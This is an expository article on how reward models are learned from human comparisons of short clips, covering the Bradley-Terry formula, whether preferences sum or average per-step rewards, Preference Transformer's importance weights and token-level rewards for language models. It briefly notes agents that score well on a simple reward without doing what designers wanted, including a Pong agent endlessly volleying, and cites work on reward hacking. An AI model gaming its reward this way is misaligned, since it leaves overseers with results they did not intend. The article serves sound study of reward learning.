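# Why reward models learned from preferences can miss the underlying reward, and the assumption that a preference averages per-step rewards

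## How a reward is learned from comparisons of short clips

Preference-based reinforcement learning methods train an artificial agent, such as a simulated robot or a game-playing program, on people's comparisons of its behaviour. A person watches two short clips and picks the better one. An algorithm uses hundreds or thousands of these choices to work out a score for each action, and the agent learns to act in ways that score highly. Because people judge whole clips, the algorithm needs an assumption about how those judgements depend on the individual moments. The usual assumption is that people add up or average the value of every moment, giving each equal weight. Researchers disagree about whether people judge clips this way, and about how much the trained agent's performance suffers if they do not.

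### Reinforcement learning and its reward

A reinforcement learning agent acts in a sequence of steps. At each step it observes the current state (for a walking robot, the angles and speeds of its joints), takes an action (a torque at each joint) and arrives in a new state. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Ordinarily the environment also returns a per-step reward, a number for how good that action was in that state. A designer might make the reward proportional to forward speed to get a robot to walk, or subtract a point for every step it spends in a maze to get it to leave quickly.

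The agent's aim is to maximise the return, the sum of the rewards it collects over time. Most formulations discount later rewards by multiplying a reward that arrives $t$ steps from now by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 on three successive steps give a return of 0.2 + 0.45 + 0.243, or about 0.89, compared with an undiscounted sum of 1.0. Because the agent maximises the return, an action with a low immediate reward can still be the right one if better rewards follow.

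All this assumes that somebody can write the reward down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. It is unclear what function of the robot's sensor readings would express either task, and an agent trained on a simple approximation often scores well without doing what its designer wanted. People could demonstrate some tasks instead, but they would struggle to demonstrate the movements of a machine with many joints and a body unlike their own. Grading the agent as it learns is also impractical, since deep reinforcement learning may need thousands of hours of experience. Comparisons are much easier for people, who only have to recognise the better of two behaviours. Christiano and colleagues found that people compared clips far more consistently than they assigned absolute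 scores.

### From clips to a policy

Most methods turn comparisons into behaviour in two stages, an approach that Xu, Suresh and colleagues (2024) call two-step learning in *Two-Step Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Actions*. The first stage fits a reward model, usually a neural network that takes a state and an action and outputs a per-step reward. The second trains a policy on those rewards with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, as if they came from the environment. Xu and colleagues say the approach is popular because it is modular, with well-developed methods for each stage, and because the learned reward describes the task compactly and can be reused for other purposes.

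People compare segments, which are short runs of states and actions, $\sigma = (s_0, a_0, \ldots, s_{k-1}, a_{k-1})$, shown as video clips. Christiano and colleagues used clips of one to two seconds. They had tried single frames, but these would have needed many more comparisons. Longer clips gave the reward model more information per clip but less per frame, so they chose roughly the shortest length at which people no longer spent most of their time working out what was happening. Whole episodes would be slow to watch, and they also make it harder to tell which part of the behaviour led to the preference, a drawback that *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) acknowledges in its own use of full trajectories.

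Next, people label pairs of segments. For each pair, they can prefer either segment or call the two equal. Christiano and colleagues also let people mark a pair as incomparable, and discarded those pairs. An algorithm then adjusts the reward model until it predicts the labels well. The fitted model can assign a reward to any state and action, including the great majority that no person watched, and the policy trains on these rewards.

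Akrour and colleagues had learned from comparisons of whole trajectories in 2012 and 2014, and Wilson and colleagues had compared short segments in 2012, though with simulated feedback and hand-coded features. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues extended the approach to deep neural networks and showed that it was practical. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison on average, and each task needed between half an hour and five hours of their time. With 700 human comparisons per task, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each. The agent beat ordinary reinforcement learning in the driving game Enduro but never got past the first level of Qbert. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, for which they had no reward function, using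 900 comparisons in under an hour.

"Nearly matched" here refers to the benchmark reward, which the designers of a test environment wrote into it. This reward is convenient to measure against, but it can differ from the underlying reward, the unobservable per-step reward that supposedly lies behind a person's preferences. For example, the standard robotics tasks penalise large torques, which a person watching a video cannot see, so Christiano and colleagues removed that penalty. In many other experiments, the labels come from a scripted teacher instead of a person. This program adds up the benchmark reward over each segment and labels the segment with the larger total as preferred, so its labels satisfy the usual assumption about preferences by construction.

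Researchers run the pipeline in two settings. In the online setting, fitting and training alternate. People compare clips of the agent's latest behaviour, researchers update the reward model, and the agent trains on the updated model. In the offline setting, all the data comes from a fixed set of recorded behaviour. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (An, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes the typical offline arrangement. People label a small set of segment pairs (between 100 and 500 in the paper's experiments), and a reward model fitted to those pairs then labels a much larger dataset that has no rewards or preferences attached. An offline algorithm learns a policy from the result without interacting with the environment.

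The damage a faulty reward model can do depends partly on whether new comparisons are collected during training. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all their comparisons at the start, performance was poor, because the agent moved on to situations that the early clips had not covered. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and repeated the same volley endlessly. Online feedback can correct this drift. Offline methods cannot collect new comparisons, so they commonly keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour.

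### The formula that links rewards to choices

Fitting a reward model to choices takes a preference model, a formula for the probability that a person prefers one segment to another given some reward function. The standard formula begins with the partial return of each segment, the plain sum of its per-step rewards:

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(s^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

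Here $\hat r$ is the reward model and $\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2$ means that the person prefers the first segment. The form comes from a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The probability depends only on the difference between the two sums. It is one half when they are equal and approaches 1 as the first sum grows relative to the second. Christiano and colleagues compare this with Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other.

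Summing the rewards assumes that every step in a clip has equal weight. This equal-weight assumption is the one in dispute. It means that a second of stumbling counts as much at the start of a clip as at the end, and a dull step counts as much as a dramatic one. Some authors use an average instead of a sum, but for clips of equal length the two differ only by a constant factor, which can be removed by rescaling the rewards. The sum also leaves out discounting. Christiano and colleagues note in a footnote that this treats people as indifferent to when things happen within a clip, and that a discounted sum would also have been reasonable.

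A loss function measures how badly the predictions fit the labels. For one pair the cross-entropy loss is

$$\ell = -\left[(1-y)\log P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) + y \log P(\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1)\right]$$

where $y$ is 0 if the person chose the first segment, 1 if the second, and 0.5 for a tie. The loss is small when the model gave a high probability to the choice that the person made. For a tie it is smallest when the two sums are equal. Training consists of changing the reward model so that the average loss over all labelled pairs falls. Christiano and colleagues added several refinements, among them an allowance for a 10% chance that the person answers at random, since people make some slips however obvious the right choice is.

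The 2017 formula is still the default nine years later. *PrefO2O* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) transfers preferences from one robot task to another so that the new task needs no human labels, but its reward learning starts from the same unweighted sum, Bradley-Terry probability and cross-entropy loss. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard offline setting that uses the same three components, with an added constant that divides the sums. *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) proposes a different preference model but notes that most of the literature assumes the one described above.

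### What a single label teaches

In an example with two segments of three steps each, the current reward model assigns rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to the steps of the first segment, which sum to 1.0, and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 to the steps of the second, which sum to 0.5. The formula converts the difference of 0.5 into a probability of $1/(1+e^{-0.5})$, or about 0.62, that a person prefers the first segment. The loss is $-\log 0.62$, or about 0.47, if the person chooses the first segment, and about 0.97 if the person chooses the second.

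To reduce the loss, training follows its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as each per-step reward changes. When the person has chosen the first segment,

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t)} = -(1 - P), \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \hat r(s^2_t, a^2_t)} = 1 - P$$

where $P$ is the predicted probability of that choice. The right-hand sides do not depend on $t$. In the example $1 - P$ is 0.38, so the loss pushes all three rewards in the chosen segment up with a force of 0.38 and all three in the rejected segment down with the same force. If the six rewards were free to move and training took a step of one tenth of the gradient, the chosen segment would go to about 0.24, 0.54 and 0.34 and the rejected one to 0.06, 0.06 and 0.26. The predicted probability would rise from 0.62 to 0.67.

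Suppose the clips show a walking robot, and the person chose the first clip only because the robot caught its balance in the second step. The first and third steps still get the same credit as the recovery. In *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025) attribute this difficulty to the feedback, because a label records which clip the person preferred but not why.

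The label also doesn't determine how reward is divided among the steps of a segment. Per-step rewards of 1.0, 0 and 0 for the chosen segment have the same sum as 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, so they give the same probability and the same loss. *PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about a closely related model, and adds that the labels constrain only the totals over segments, while the policy is then trained on values for single steps. A more harmless ambiguity is that adding the same constant to every per-step reward changes no prediction when segments have equal length. Christiano and colleagues handled this by rescaling the learned rewards to have a mean of zero.

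A reward model can still learn different rewards for different steps, because steps also appear in other comparisons. If recoveries occur mostly in chosen clips, while ordinary strides occur equally often in chosen and rejected clips, the updates to the strides' rewards roughly cancel and those to the recoveries' rewards accumulate. A neural network spreads the effect further, because changing its output for one state also changes it for similar states. Experiments are needed to show how well a few hundred labels can distinguish the steps this way. If people really do add up equally weighted rewards, updating every step in a clip equally is the right response to a single label.

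An and colleagues doubt that a preference for a segment reflects an average of its underlying rewards, as earlier methods assume. They write that "humans may focus on a specific subset of the segment while ignoring other parts." They also report that learned reward models often fail to capture the underlying reward, and illustrate this with a plot from one simulated robot. They consider this a serious problem because the quality of the policy depends heavily on the quality of the learned reward. The passage does not separate its claims about people, reward models and policies, though any one of them could be true without the others.

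Researchers have taken four positions on how preferences relate to rewards. Many keep the assumption that every step counts equally, because it is simple and has produced capable agents. Others think some steps matter more than others, and Gao and colleagues multiply each step's reward by an importance weight before adding the rewards up. Knox and colleagues proposed in 2022 that people judge a clip by how far its decisions fall short of the best ones available, and Assmus and colleagues similarly assume that people consider what is likely to happen after the clip ends. An and colleagues propose dropping the reward model and training the policy directly on preferences.

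## The view that people add up equally weighted rewards

The papers that made the equal-weight assumption standard give little justification for it. Christiano and colleagues state it in one sentence and link the formula to the Luce-Shepard choice rule, a model common in economics and psychology of how people choose between options of different value. That rule describes how people choose between two totals, but not how they arrive at the totals. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, used the same formula for nine games, with clips of 25 steps, and gave no further argument for it. The assumption was widespread by 2022, when Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, listed a dozen works that rely on it, on subjects from Atari games to chatbots.

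*Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2022) states more openly that the formula assumes a person assesses each state and action independently, then computes an accurate unweighted sum. Bewley and Lecue attribute the assumption's appeal to "simplicity and mathematical convenience" rather than psychological evidence, and warn that it may seriously misdescribe how people judge. They used it anyway, but tried to make it more plausible by showing the two videos side by side on an endless loop with no time limit, so that people could review every part.

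Steps with equal weights can still have very different rewards. If a fall has a reward of −10 and an ordinary stride has a reward of 0.1, one fall can decide which clip is preferred. Equal weighting only rules out the same step counting for more in one clip than in another because of its position or the steps around it.

Even some judgements that seem to be about a whole clip fit a sum of equally weighted rewards. Christiano and colleagues told their raters that a robot arm that is near its target for a while and then far away is worse than one that stays at an intermediate distance. A reward equal to minus the squared distance gives the same ranking. An arm at distance 0 for two steps and distance 2 for two steps totals −8, while an arm at distance 1 for all four steps totals −4.

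### What the assumption makes possible

The main practical benefit is that fitting the formula gives a reward for every step, which any reinforcement learning algorithm can use. Christiano and colleagues used one algorithm for Atari and another for robots. Ibarz and colleagues then switched to an algorithm that learns the value of each action instead of adjusting the policy directly, and reported comparable success.

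A score for a whole sequence would be harder to learn from. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning*, compare it to delayed feedback, where the agent finds out how well it did only at the end. Learning then needs more data, because the agent has to work out which of its many actions affected the score.

The assumption also means that people judge behaviour by the same kind of quantity that the agent maximises, a sum of rewards. If people prefer clips with larger sums, the behaviour that maximises the learned reward is also the behaviour they would prefer. Bewley and Lecue show this by starting from the goal of maximising a person's overall evaluation of a trajectory and substituting the unweighted sum, which gives the standard objective of reinforcement learning without discounting.

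This is why clips of a second or two can guide behaviour that lasts much longer. A run of 1,000 steps consists of forty 25-step clips, and its total reward is the sum of theirs. If people instead judged a clip by its best moment, their judgments of clips could not simply be added up to score a whole run. An agent might maximise the sum by collecting many fairly good moments, even though people would prefer a run with a single brilliant one.

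The match is only approximate in practice, because agents usually discount future rewards. Christiano and colleagues trained their Atari agents with a discount factor of 0.99, so the last step of a 25-step clip counted about 0.79 times as much as the first. Their formula for the raters' choices weighted all steps equally, but the discrepancy is small over clips this short.

### How overlapping comparisons separate the steps

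Under this assumption, one label gives the same credit to every step in a clip, so telling the steps apart takes many labels. Additivity helps because whatever two clips have in common cancels out. Suppose one clip of a walking robot shows two strides and a recovery from a near-fall, and another shows three strides. The difference between their totals is the reward for a recovery minus the reward for a stride. If people choose the first clip 73% of the time, the formula puts that difference at 1. If they choose a third clip, with two strides and a stumble, over the three strides only 12% of the time, a stumble is worth 2 less than a stride. The formula then predicts that people will choose the clip with the recovery over the clip with the stumble 95% of the time, even though nobody has compared those two clips.

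Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019) turned this idea into a general method in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They describe each trajectory by how many times it visits each state-action pair. A trajectory's total reward is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by the reward for that pair, and a comparison of two trajectories gives information about the rewards through the difference in their counts. Their algorithm keeps a probability distribution over possible rewards and updates it after each comparison. They proved that the agent's average shortfall from the best policy goes to zero as it keeps learning, which they describe as the first guarantee of this kind for preference-based reinforcement learning. The proof applies to environments with finitely many states and actions, and its first assumption is that rewards are additive.

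The method depends on steps appearing in different combinations. If every recovery follows a stumble within the same segment, the comparisons can show only their combined reward. Short segments help because they divide behaviour into more varied pieces. Assmus and colleagues add that when each answer is a choice between two options, many short segments give more information than a few long ones of the same total length.

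Equal credit can also be a sensible starting point when data is scarce. Bewley and Lecue divide all possible states and actions into regions and give each region one reward. They argue that spreading a trajectory's evaluation evenly over its steps is the weakest assumption, since nobody knows in advance which steps were responsible for it. Each region's reward is therefore an average of the per-step evaluations of the trajectories that pass through it, with more weight for trajectories that spend longer there. They first tried to solve for all the rewards at once by least squares, but that produced extreme rewards for regions that only unusually good or bad trajectories had visited, sometimes for a single step.

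Ibarz and colleagues tested how well the fitted rewards tracked the real ones. They plotted the game's own reward against the learned reward, adding up both over stretches of 25 and 1,000 steps. With labels from a scripted teacher, the two agreed reasonably well in most of the nine games. With human labels the results varied:

| Game | Agreement between the learned reward and the game's reward, with human labels |
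|---|---|
| Enduro | Good, especially over 1,000 steps |
| Q\*bert | Missed fine distinctions over 25 steps, such as whether the agent had covered one tile or two, but good over 1,000 steps |
| Montezuma's Revenge | Poor, partly because the person penalised deaths and the game's score does not, and partly because this game is very sensitive to labelling errors |

These results partly support the assumption. The scripted teacher adds up rewards by design, so its labels show only that the fitting procedure works when the assumption is true. The plots also compare only total rewards, so they don't show how the reward is divided among the steps.

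### Sum or average

An and colleagues describe earlier work as assuming that a preference reflects an average of the underlying rewards, but the formula they give uses a sum. This makes no real difference when the segments are the same length. Suppose the sums for two four-step segments differ by 2. The formula gives a probability of 0.88 that a person prefers the segment with the higher sum. Using averages instead, which differ by 0.5, gives 0.62. Multiplying every reward by 4 brings the probability back to 0.88, and the fitting procedure can do this because nothing fixes the scale of the rewards in advance. The best policy also stays the same, because multiplying all rewards by a positive number doesn't change which behaviour earns the most.

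Knox and colleagues similarly point out that changing the temperature of the choice model, which sets how sharply people distinguish between totals, has the same effect as rescaling the rewards. They note an exception when the loss includes other terms that depend on the size of the rewards. Ibarz and colleagues used such a term, a penalty on large outputs, so switching from sums to averages could change their fit slightly unless the penalty is adjusted to match. They also rescaled the learned rewards to a fixed spread before training the agent, which removes any remaining difference in scale.

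Most work on robots and games, including that of Taranovic and colleagues, uses segments of one fixed length. Knox and colleagues also assume that the two segments in a pair are the same length.

When two segments differ in length, summing and averaging their rewards can rank them differently. Suppose one segment has two steps of reward 1 and another has four steps of reward 0.75. The sums are 2 and 3, so the longer segment is preferred with probability 0.73. The averages are 1 and 0.75, so the shorter one is preferred with probability 0.56. The ranking by sum also depends on where zero is set. Subtracting 1 from every reward changes the sums to 0 and −1, and the shorter segment then ranks higher on both measures.

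Whether the sum or the average is right depends on whether length itself matters. Yang and colleagues consider the sum natural for a robot that should stand or walk for as long as possible, since every extra step upright is an achievement. The sum is also right for an agent that loses a point for each step it spends in a maze. Escaping in 5 steps gives a total of −5 and escaping in 50 gives −50, but the average is −1 in both cases. For a written summary, extra length isn't a merit. If every word earns a positive reward, a sum favours long summaries whatever their quality. Yang and colleagues therefore offer the average as an alternative, and multiply it by the typical length of the texts to keep the scores on the same scale as a sum.

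### A person who watches one moment at random

An and colleagues object that people may ignore parts of a segment, but their preferences could still reflect the average reward. Suppose a person judges each segment by a single step, and every step is equally likely to be chosen, whatever happens in it. The segment's expected score is then exactly the average of its per-step rewards. A single label may mislead, because the person may have judged the segment by its worst step, but such errors tend to cancel out across many labels.

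How well they cancel depends on the link function, the curve that converts a difference in scores into a probability. Novoseller and colleagues use a straight line for their proof: the probability is one half plus a constant $c$ times the difference. If the person happens to watch step $i$ of the first clip and step $j$ of the second, then averaging over all the possibilities gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac{1}{2} + c\,(r^1_i - r^2_j)\right] = \tfrac{1}{2} + c\,(\bar r^1 - \bar r^2)$$

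where $\bar r^1$ and $\bar r^2$ are the average rewards of the two clips. This is the same probability as for a person who watches everything and compares the averages. With a straight-line link, the labels of these two people are therefore statistically indistinguishable.

The standard formula uses a logistic curve, which is nearly straight around zero but flattens further out, where the result is only approximate. For example, suppose one clip has rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 4, and the other has 0.5 at every step. The averages are 1 and 0.5, and a person who compares them prefers the first clip with probability 0.62. A person who watches one random step sees a 0 three times out of four and then chooses the first clip with probability 0.38. One time in four, this person sees the 4 and chooses the first clip with probability 0.97. The overall probability is 0.53, a weaker preference in the same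 direction. But if all the rewards are doubled, the two people's probabilities become 0.73 and 0.45, so the person who watches one step now tends to choose the other clip. The defence works well only when the differences between single steps are small compared with the noise in people's choices.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a more general result about hidden context, meaning anything that influences a person's choice but is not an input to the learned model. The step that a person happened to watch counts as hidden context. The paper proves that, with unlimited comparisons, the learned scores rank the options by their expected value if the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option, independently for each. For clips, this means that rewards must vary about as much within one clip as within another.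 The example breaks this condition because the first clip contains one outstanding moment and the second is even throughout.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, without that condition, the learned scores follow the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it beats the others on average. When values are roughly normally distributed, this rule gives too little weight to extreme ones. A clip with a single superb or disastrous moment would then receive a score too close to the middle.

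Inattention does much more harm when it depends on what happens in the clip. Suppose one clip shows a robot taking three good strides worth 1 each and stumbling once, worth −2, while another shows it standing still, worth 0 throughout. The first clip has the higher average, 0.25 against 0. But if the person always notices only the stumble, they compare −2 with 0 and choose the first clip only 12% of the time. Collecting more labels doesn't correct this, because the bias is always in the same direction.

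A reward model that averages the steps can reproduce this person's choices only by exaggerating the stumble's penalty. With strides still at 1, the stumble has to be worth −11 for the clip to average −2. An agent trained on that reward might hardly walk. The person would also rate a clip with two strides and two stumbles at −2, but the model can match that only if each stumble is worth −5, so no single value fits both clips.

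Habits tied to position, such as judging a clip by its last step, fall somewhere between these cases. If clips start and stop at arbitrary points, any kind of step can come last, so over many clips each kind will sometimes be the one judged. Steps that usually come just before good ones would still get some undeserved credit. An and colleagues' objection is therefore strongest if particular events draw people's attention, and showing that people miss parts of a clip is not enough to establish it.

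### Why language models are a different case

The assumption takes another form when people compare chatbot responses. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so each token could count as a step. But the reward model commonly gives the whole response one score, as if writing it were a single action. There are then no separate steps to weight, and the score goes directly into the preference formula. An and colleagues point out that this requires assuming, in the reinforcement learning stage, that the reward arrives only at the end of the output. The comparisons are also simpler than those between robot clips, because both responses answer the same prompt and are complete, and adding a given token always has the same result. Knox and colleagues show that under these conditions their own rival model of preferences makes the same predictions as the sum.

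The drawback is that comparisons of whole responses provide little information about the parts. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) proves that these comparisons leave the rewards of unfinished responses arbitrary, since many different divisions among the tokens give the same total. Researchers who want finer feedback have to add a rule for dividing the score. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) splits the score among sentences, then splits each sentence's share among its tokens. The sentence rewards still add up to the original score. Yang and colleagues instead learn token rewards that combine into a score for the whole text. In a 2025 update, they reported that this approach beat one-step scoring on three benchmarks. On Arena-Hard, one of the three, a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters scored 49.3 with token rewards and 36.6 without them.

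Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model, and its implied reward for a response is also a sum. For each token, it takes the logarithm of the ratio between the token's probability under the trained model and its probability under the original model, then adds these up. Responses vary in length, so the choice between sum and average matters here too. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a language model, replaces the sum with the average so that differences in length aren't mistaken for differences in quality. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) compares averaging with scoring the same number of randomly chosen tokens from each response. The two methods gave comparable rewards, much as the reward at a randomly chosen moment in a clip equals the clip's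 average in expectation.

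## The view that some moments count more than others

A weighted sum can match the choices of a person who notices only a robot's stumbles, which an equal-weight sum cannot do. If a stumble is worth −2 and all the weight is on the stumbles, every clip with at least one stumble scores −2, however many strides or stumbles it has.

Researchers who take this view change the standard formula in two ways, often together. They multiply each step's reward by an importance weight, and they make the reward non-Markovian, meaning that it can depend on what happened earlier in the clip as well as on the current state and action. Much of the evidence for importance weights comes from experiments that combined the two changes.

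### Rewards that depend on what came before

People watch a clip in order, so earlier events can colour their judgment of later ones. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, kept the equal-weight sum but added a hidden state $h$, a running summary that changes at every step:

$$G(\sigma) = \sum_t R(s_t, a_t, h_{t+1}), \qquad h_{t+1} = \delta(h_t, s_t, a_t)$$

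Here $G$ is the person's overall score for the clip and $\delta$ is the rule that updates the summary. The mathematics is the same whether the hidden state stands for a fact about the environment that the recorded state leaves out or for something in the viewer's mind, such as a mood or a bias.

In one task tested by Early and colleagues, an agent moves around a square and earns reward in a treasure zone only if it has already collected a key elsewhere. The recorded state contains only the agent's position, so the same position in the treasure zone is worth 1 with the key and 0 without it. They trained an LSTM, a neural network that carries a memory through a sequence, to predict the total reward of whole trajectories. Its mean squared error was 0.39, compared with 7.76 for a network that scored each step on its own. The LSTM also recovered the individual rewards more accurately, although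 the training data contained only totals. They then gave the agent the LSTM's hidden state along with the reward, so that its policy could depend on whether it had the key. Agents without this information performed poorly even when they trained on the true reward.

The experiments show that a network can recover this kind of structure where it exists. They don't show that people judge clips this way, because a program supplied all the labels. The labels were also exact totals, which carry far more information than a choice between two clips.

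A reward that depends on history can have the same effect as importance weights. In the simplest version of their method, Early and colleagues score the clip up to each step and treat the change since the previous step as that step's reward. This works for any rule that turns a clip into a score. Suppose a person judges a clip by its worst moment, and its steps are worth 1, 1, −2 and 1. After each step, the worst value so far is 1, 1, −2 and −2, so the step rewards are 1, 0, −3 and 0. Their equal-weight sum is −2, which matches the person's score. Preferences alone therefore can't establish whether people weight steps unequally or value each step in light of earlier ones.

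### How Preference Transformer calculates the weights

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, made both changes. They cite psychological and eye-tracking research on people's sensitivity to striking moments, and they propose that preferences follow a weighted sum:

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp \sum_t w^1_t\, \hat r^1_t}{\exp \sum_t w^1_t\, \hat r^1_t + \exp \sum_t w^2_t\, \hat r^2_t}$$

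The reward $\hat r_t$ depends on the clip up to step $t$, while the importance weight $w_t$ also depends on what happens after step $t$.

Both come from a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. Its central operation is attention, which lets the output for one element of a sequence draw on the others to varying degrees. The calculation has three stages:

1. A causal transformer processes the states and actions in order. "Causal" means that its output for step $t$ uses only the steps up to $t$.
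2. A second component, the preference attention layer, converts each output into a reward $\hat r_t$ and two vectors, a query $q_t$ and a key $k_t$.
3. For each step $i$, the layer takes the dot product of $q_i$ with every key in the clip. A softmax function converts these numbers into positive shares that add up to 1.

The importance weight of step $t$ is the average of the shares it receives from all $H$ steps in the clip:

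$$w_t = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{H} \operatorname{softmax}\big(\langle q_i, k_1\rangle, \ldots, \langle q_i, k_H\rangle\big)_t$$

Each of the $H$ sets of shares adds up to 1, so their average does too, and $\sum_t w_t = 1$. If all the dot products are equal, every share is $1/H$. Every weight is then $1/H$ as well, and the clip's score becomes

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} \frac{1}{H}\,\hat r_t = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\hat r_t$$

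which is the plain average. For clips of one length, this is the standard model up to a rescaling of the rewards, provided that the rewards also ignore history.

Unequal weights can reverse the predicted preference. If a clip shows a robot taking three strides worth 1 each and stumbling once, worth −2, the average reward is 0.25. The formula then gives a probability of 0.56 that a person prefers this clip to one of a robot standing still, which scores 0. With a weight of 0.7 on the stumble and 0.1 on each stride, the first clip's score falls to −1.1 and the probability falls to 0.25.

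The weights also change how much credit each step receives from a label. The loss now pushes up each reward in the chosen clip in proportion to $(1 - P)\,w_t$ instead of $1 - P$, so a step with a weight of 0.7 receives seven times as much credit as one with a weight of 0.1. The labels don't specify the weights, so training adjusts them together with the rewards until the model predicts people's choices.

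### How much the weights contribute

The clips in Kim and colleagues' experiments were 100 steps long, or about three seconds. The researchers labelled the pairs themselves, between 100 and 1,000 per dataset, because they expected crowdworkers' labels to be noisier. Labelling took no more than ten minutes for most datasets. They then trained policies offline, using the same reinforcement learning algorithm for every reward model. The two baseline reward models both weight every step equally, but one has no access to history and the other is built on Early and colleagues' LSTM.

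| Tasks | Equal weights, no history | Equal weights, with history (LSTM) | Preference Transformer | Benchmark reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze: a four-legged robot finds its way through a maze | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 | 58.8 |
| Locomotion: one-legged and two-legged robots move forward | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 | 84.4 |
| Manipulation: a robot arm lifts a cube or moves a can | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 | 78.6 |

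The manipulation scores are success rates in per cent. On the other tasks, a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

The LSTM baseline helps separate the effect of history from the effect of the weights. Adding history to an equal-weight model raised the score by 4 points in the mazes and 9 in locomotion, but lowered it by 4 in manipulation. Going from the LSTM to Preference Transformer raised the score by 25, 13 and 6 points, respectively. This suggests that the weights matter more than history, but the second comparison also replaces an LSTM with a transformer. Kim and colleagues' baselines did not include a transformer with its weights fixed at $1/H$, which would have isolated the effect of the weights. Preference Transformer also beat both baselines in the mazes when the labels came from a scripted teacher that weights every step equally.

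The benefit of history is clearer in another of their demonstrations, in which the researchers used 300 human comparisons to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do double backflips. An agent with a Markovian reward failed to learn the trick because the robot's current pose doesn't show how many times it has turned over.

The locomotion result depends heavily on one of the four datasets, on which the equal-weight model scored 11.6 and Preference Transformer 84.5. That dataset accounts for 18 of the 21 points between their averages. Gao, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, refitted both models to the same human labels with their own code. The equal-weight model then scored 64.3 on that dataset and averaged 77.7 across all four, compared with 80.6 for Preference Transformer. They found that choices such as how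 to normalise the learned rewards can greatly affect performance, so much of the original gap may have come from such choices.

Results on Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, are also mixed, and the maze tasks remain the strongest evidence for Preference Transformer. Gao, Shi and colleagues used eight Meta-World tasks with 200 labels each and found that Preference Transformer succeeded 39% of the time on average, against 42% for the equal-weight model. It never succeeded on a sweeping task. Taranovic and colleagues used ten tasks with 500 comparisons each, and Preference Transformer averaged 73.5%, against 70.7% for an equal-weight method. They also collected labels for two of the tasks from ten people outside the research team. With those labels, Preference Transformer was ahead by 2 points on one task and 13 on the other.

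Kim and colleagues also plotted the weights and rewards over two clips from a large maze, one successful and one not. The weights spiked when the robot turned right towards the goal in the successful clip and when it flipped over in the other. The rewards, by contrast, rose as the robot approached the goal and fell when it flipped. The researchers conclude that the model identifies the events that were critical to people's decisions.

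The spikes have other possible explanations. Under the labelling instructions for the maze tasks, labellers had to mark down a falling robot even if it was closer to the goal, so falls mattered partly because of that rule. The fitting procedure also favours spikes. The model can reduce its loss by moving weight towards the lowest-reward steps in a rejected clip, which lowers the clip's score, and towards the highest-reward steps in a chosen clip, which raises it. This would tend to produce spikes at a flip and at a decisive turn, wherever the labellers were looking. Gao, Shi and colleagues also consider the weights difficult to interpret, because the only training signal is a label for the whole clip.

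### The weights disappear when the policy is trained

The main objection to Preference Transformer is that its second stage discards the importance weights. Once the model fits the preferences, Kim and colleagues use it to label every step in the dataset with a reward $\hat r_t$, calculated from the latest 100 steps. The policy then maximises an ordinary discounted sum of these rewards, which gives no extra weight to the steps a viewer would have noticed.

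This can reverse the preference the model learned. In the example with the stumble, the weighted score of −1.1 correctly predicts that people prefer a robot standing still. But the clip's unweighted rewards add up to 1, so a policy trained on them would walk and stumble rather than stand still.

The preferences also don't determine how to divide a step's influence between its weight and its reward. Four steps with rewards of 4, 0, 0 and 0 and equal weights have a score of 1. Four steps with rewards of 1 each also have a score of 1, whatever their weights. Only the first set of rewards shows which step the agent should repeat. This adds to the ambiguity of the standard model, because each step now has two unknowns instead of one.

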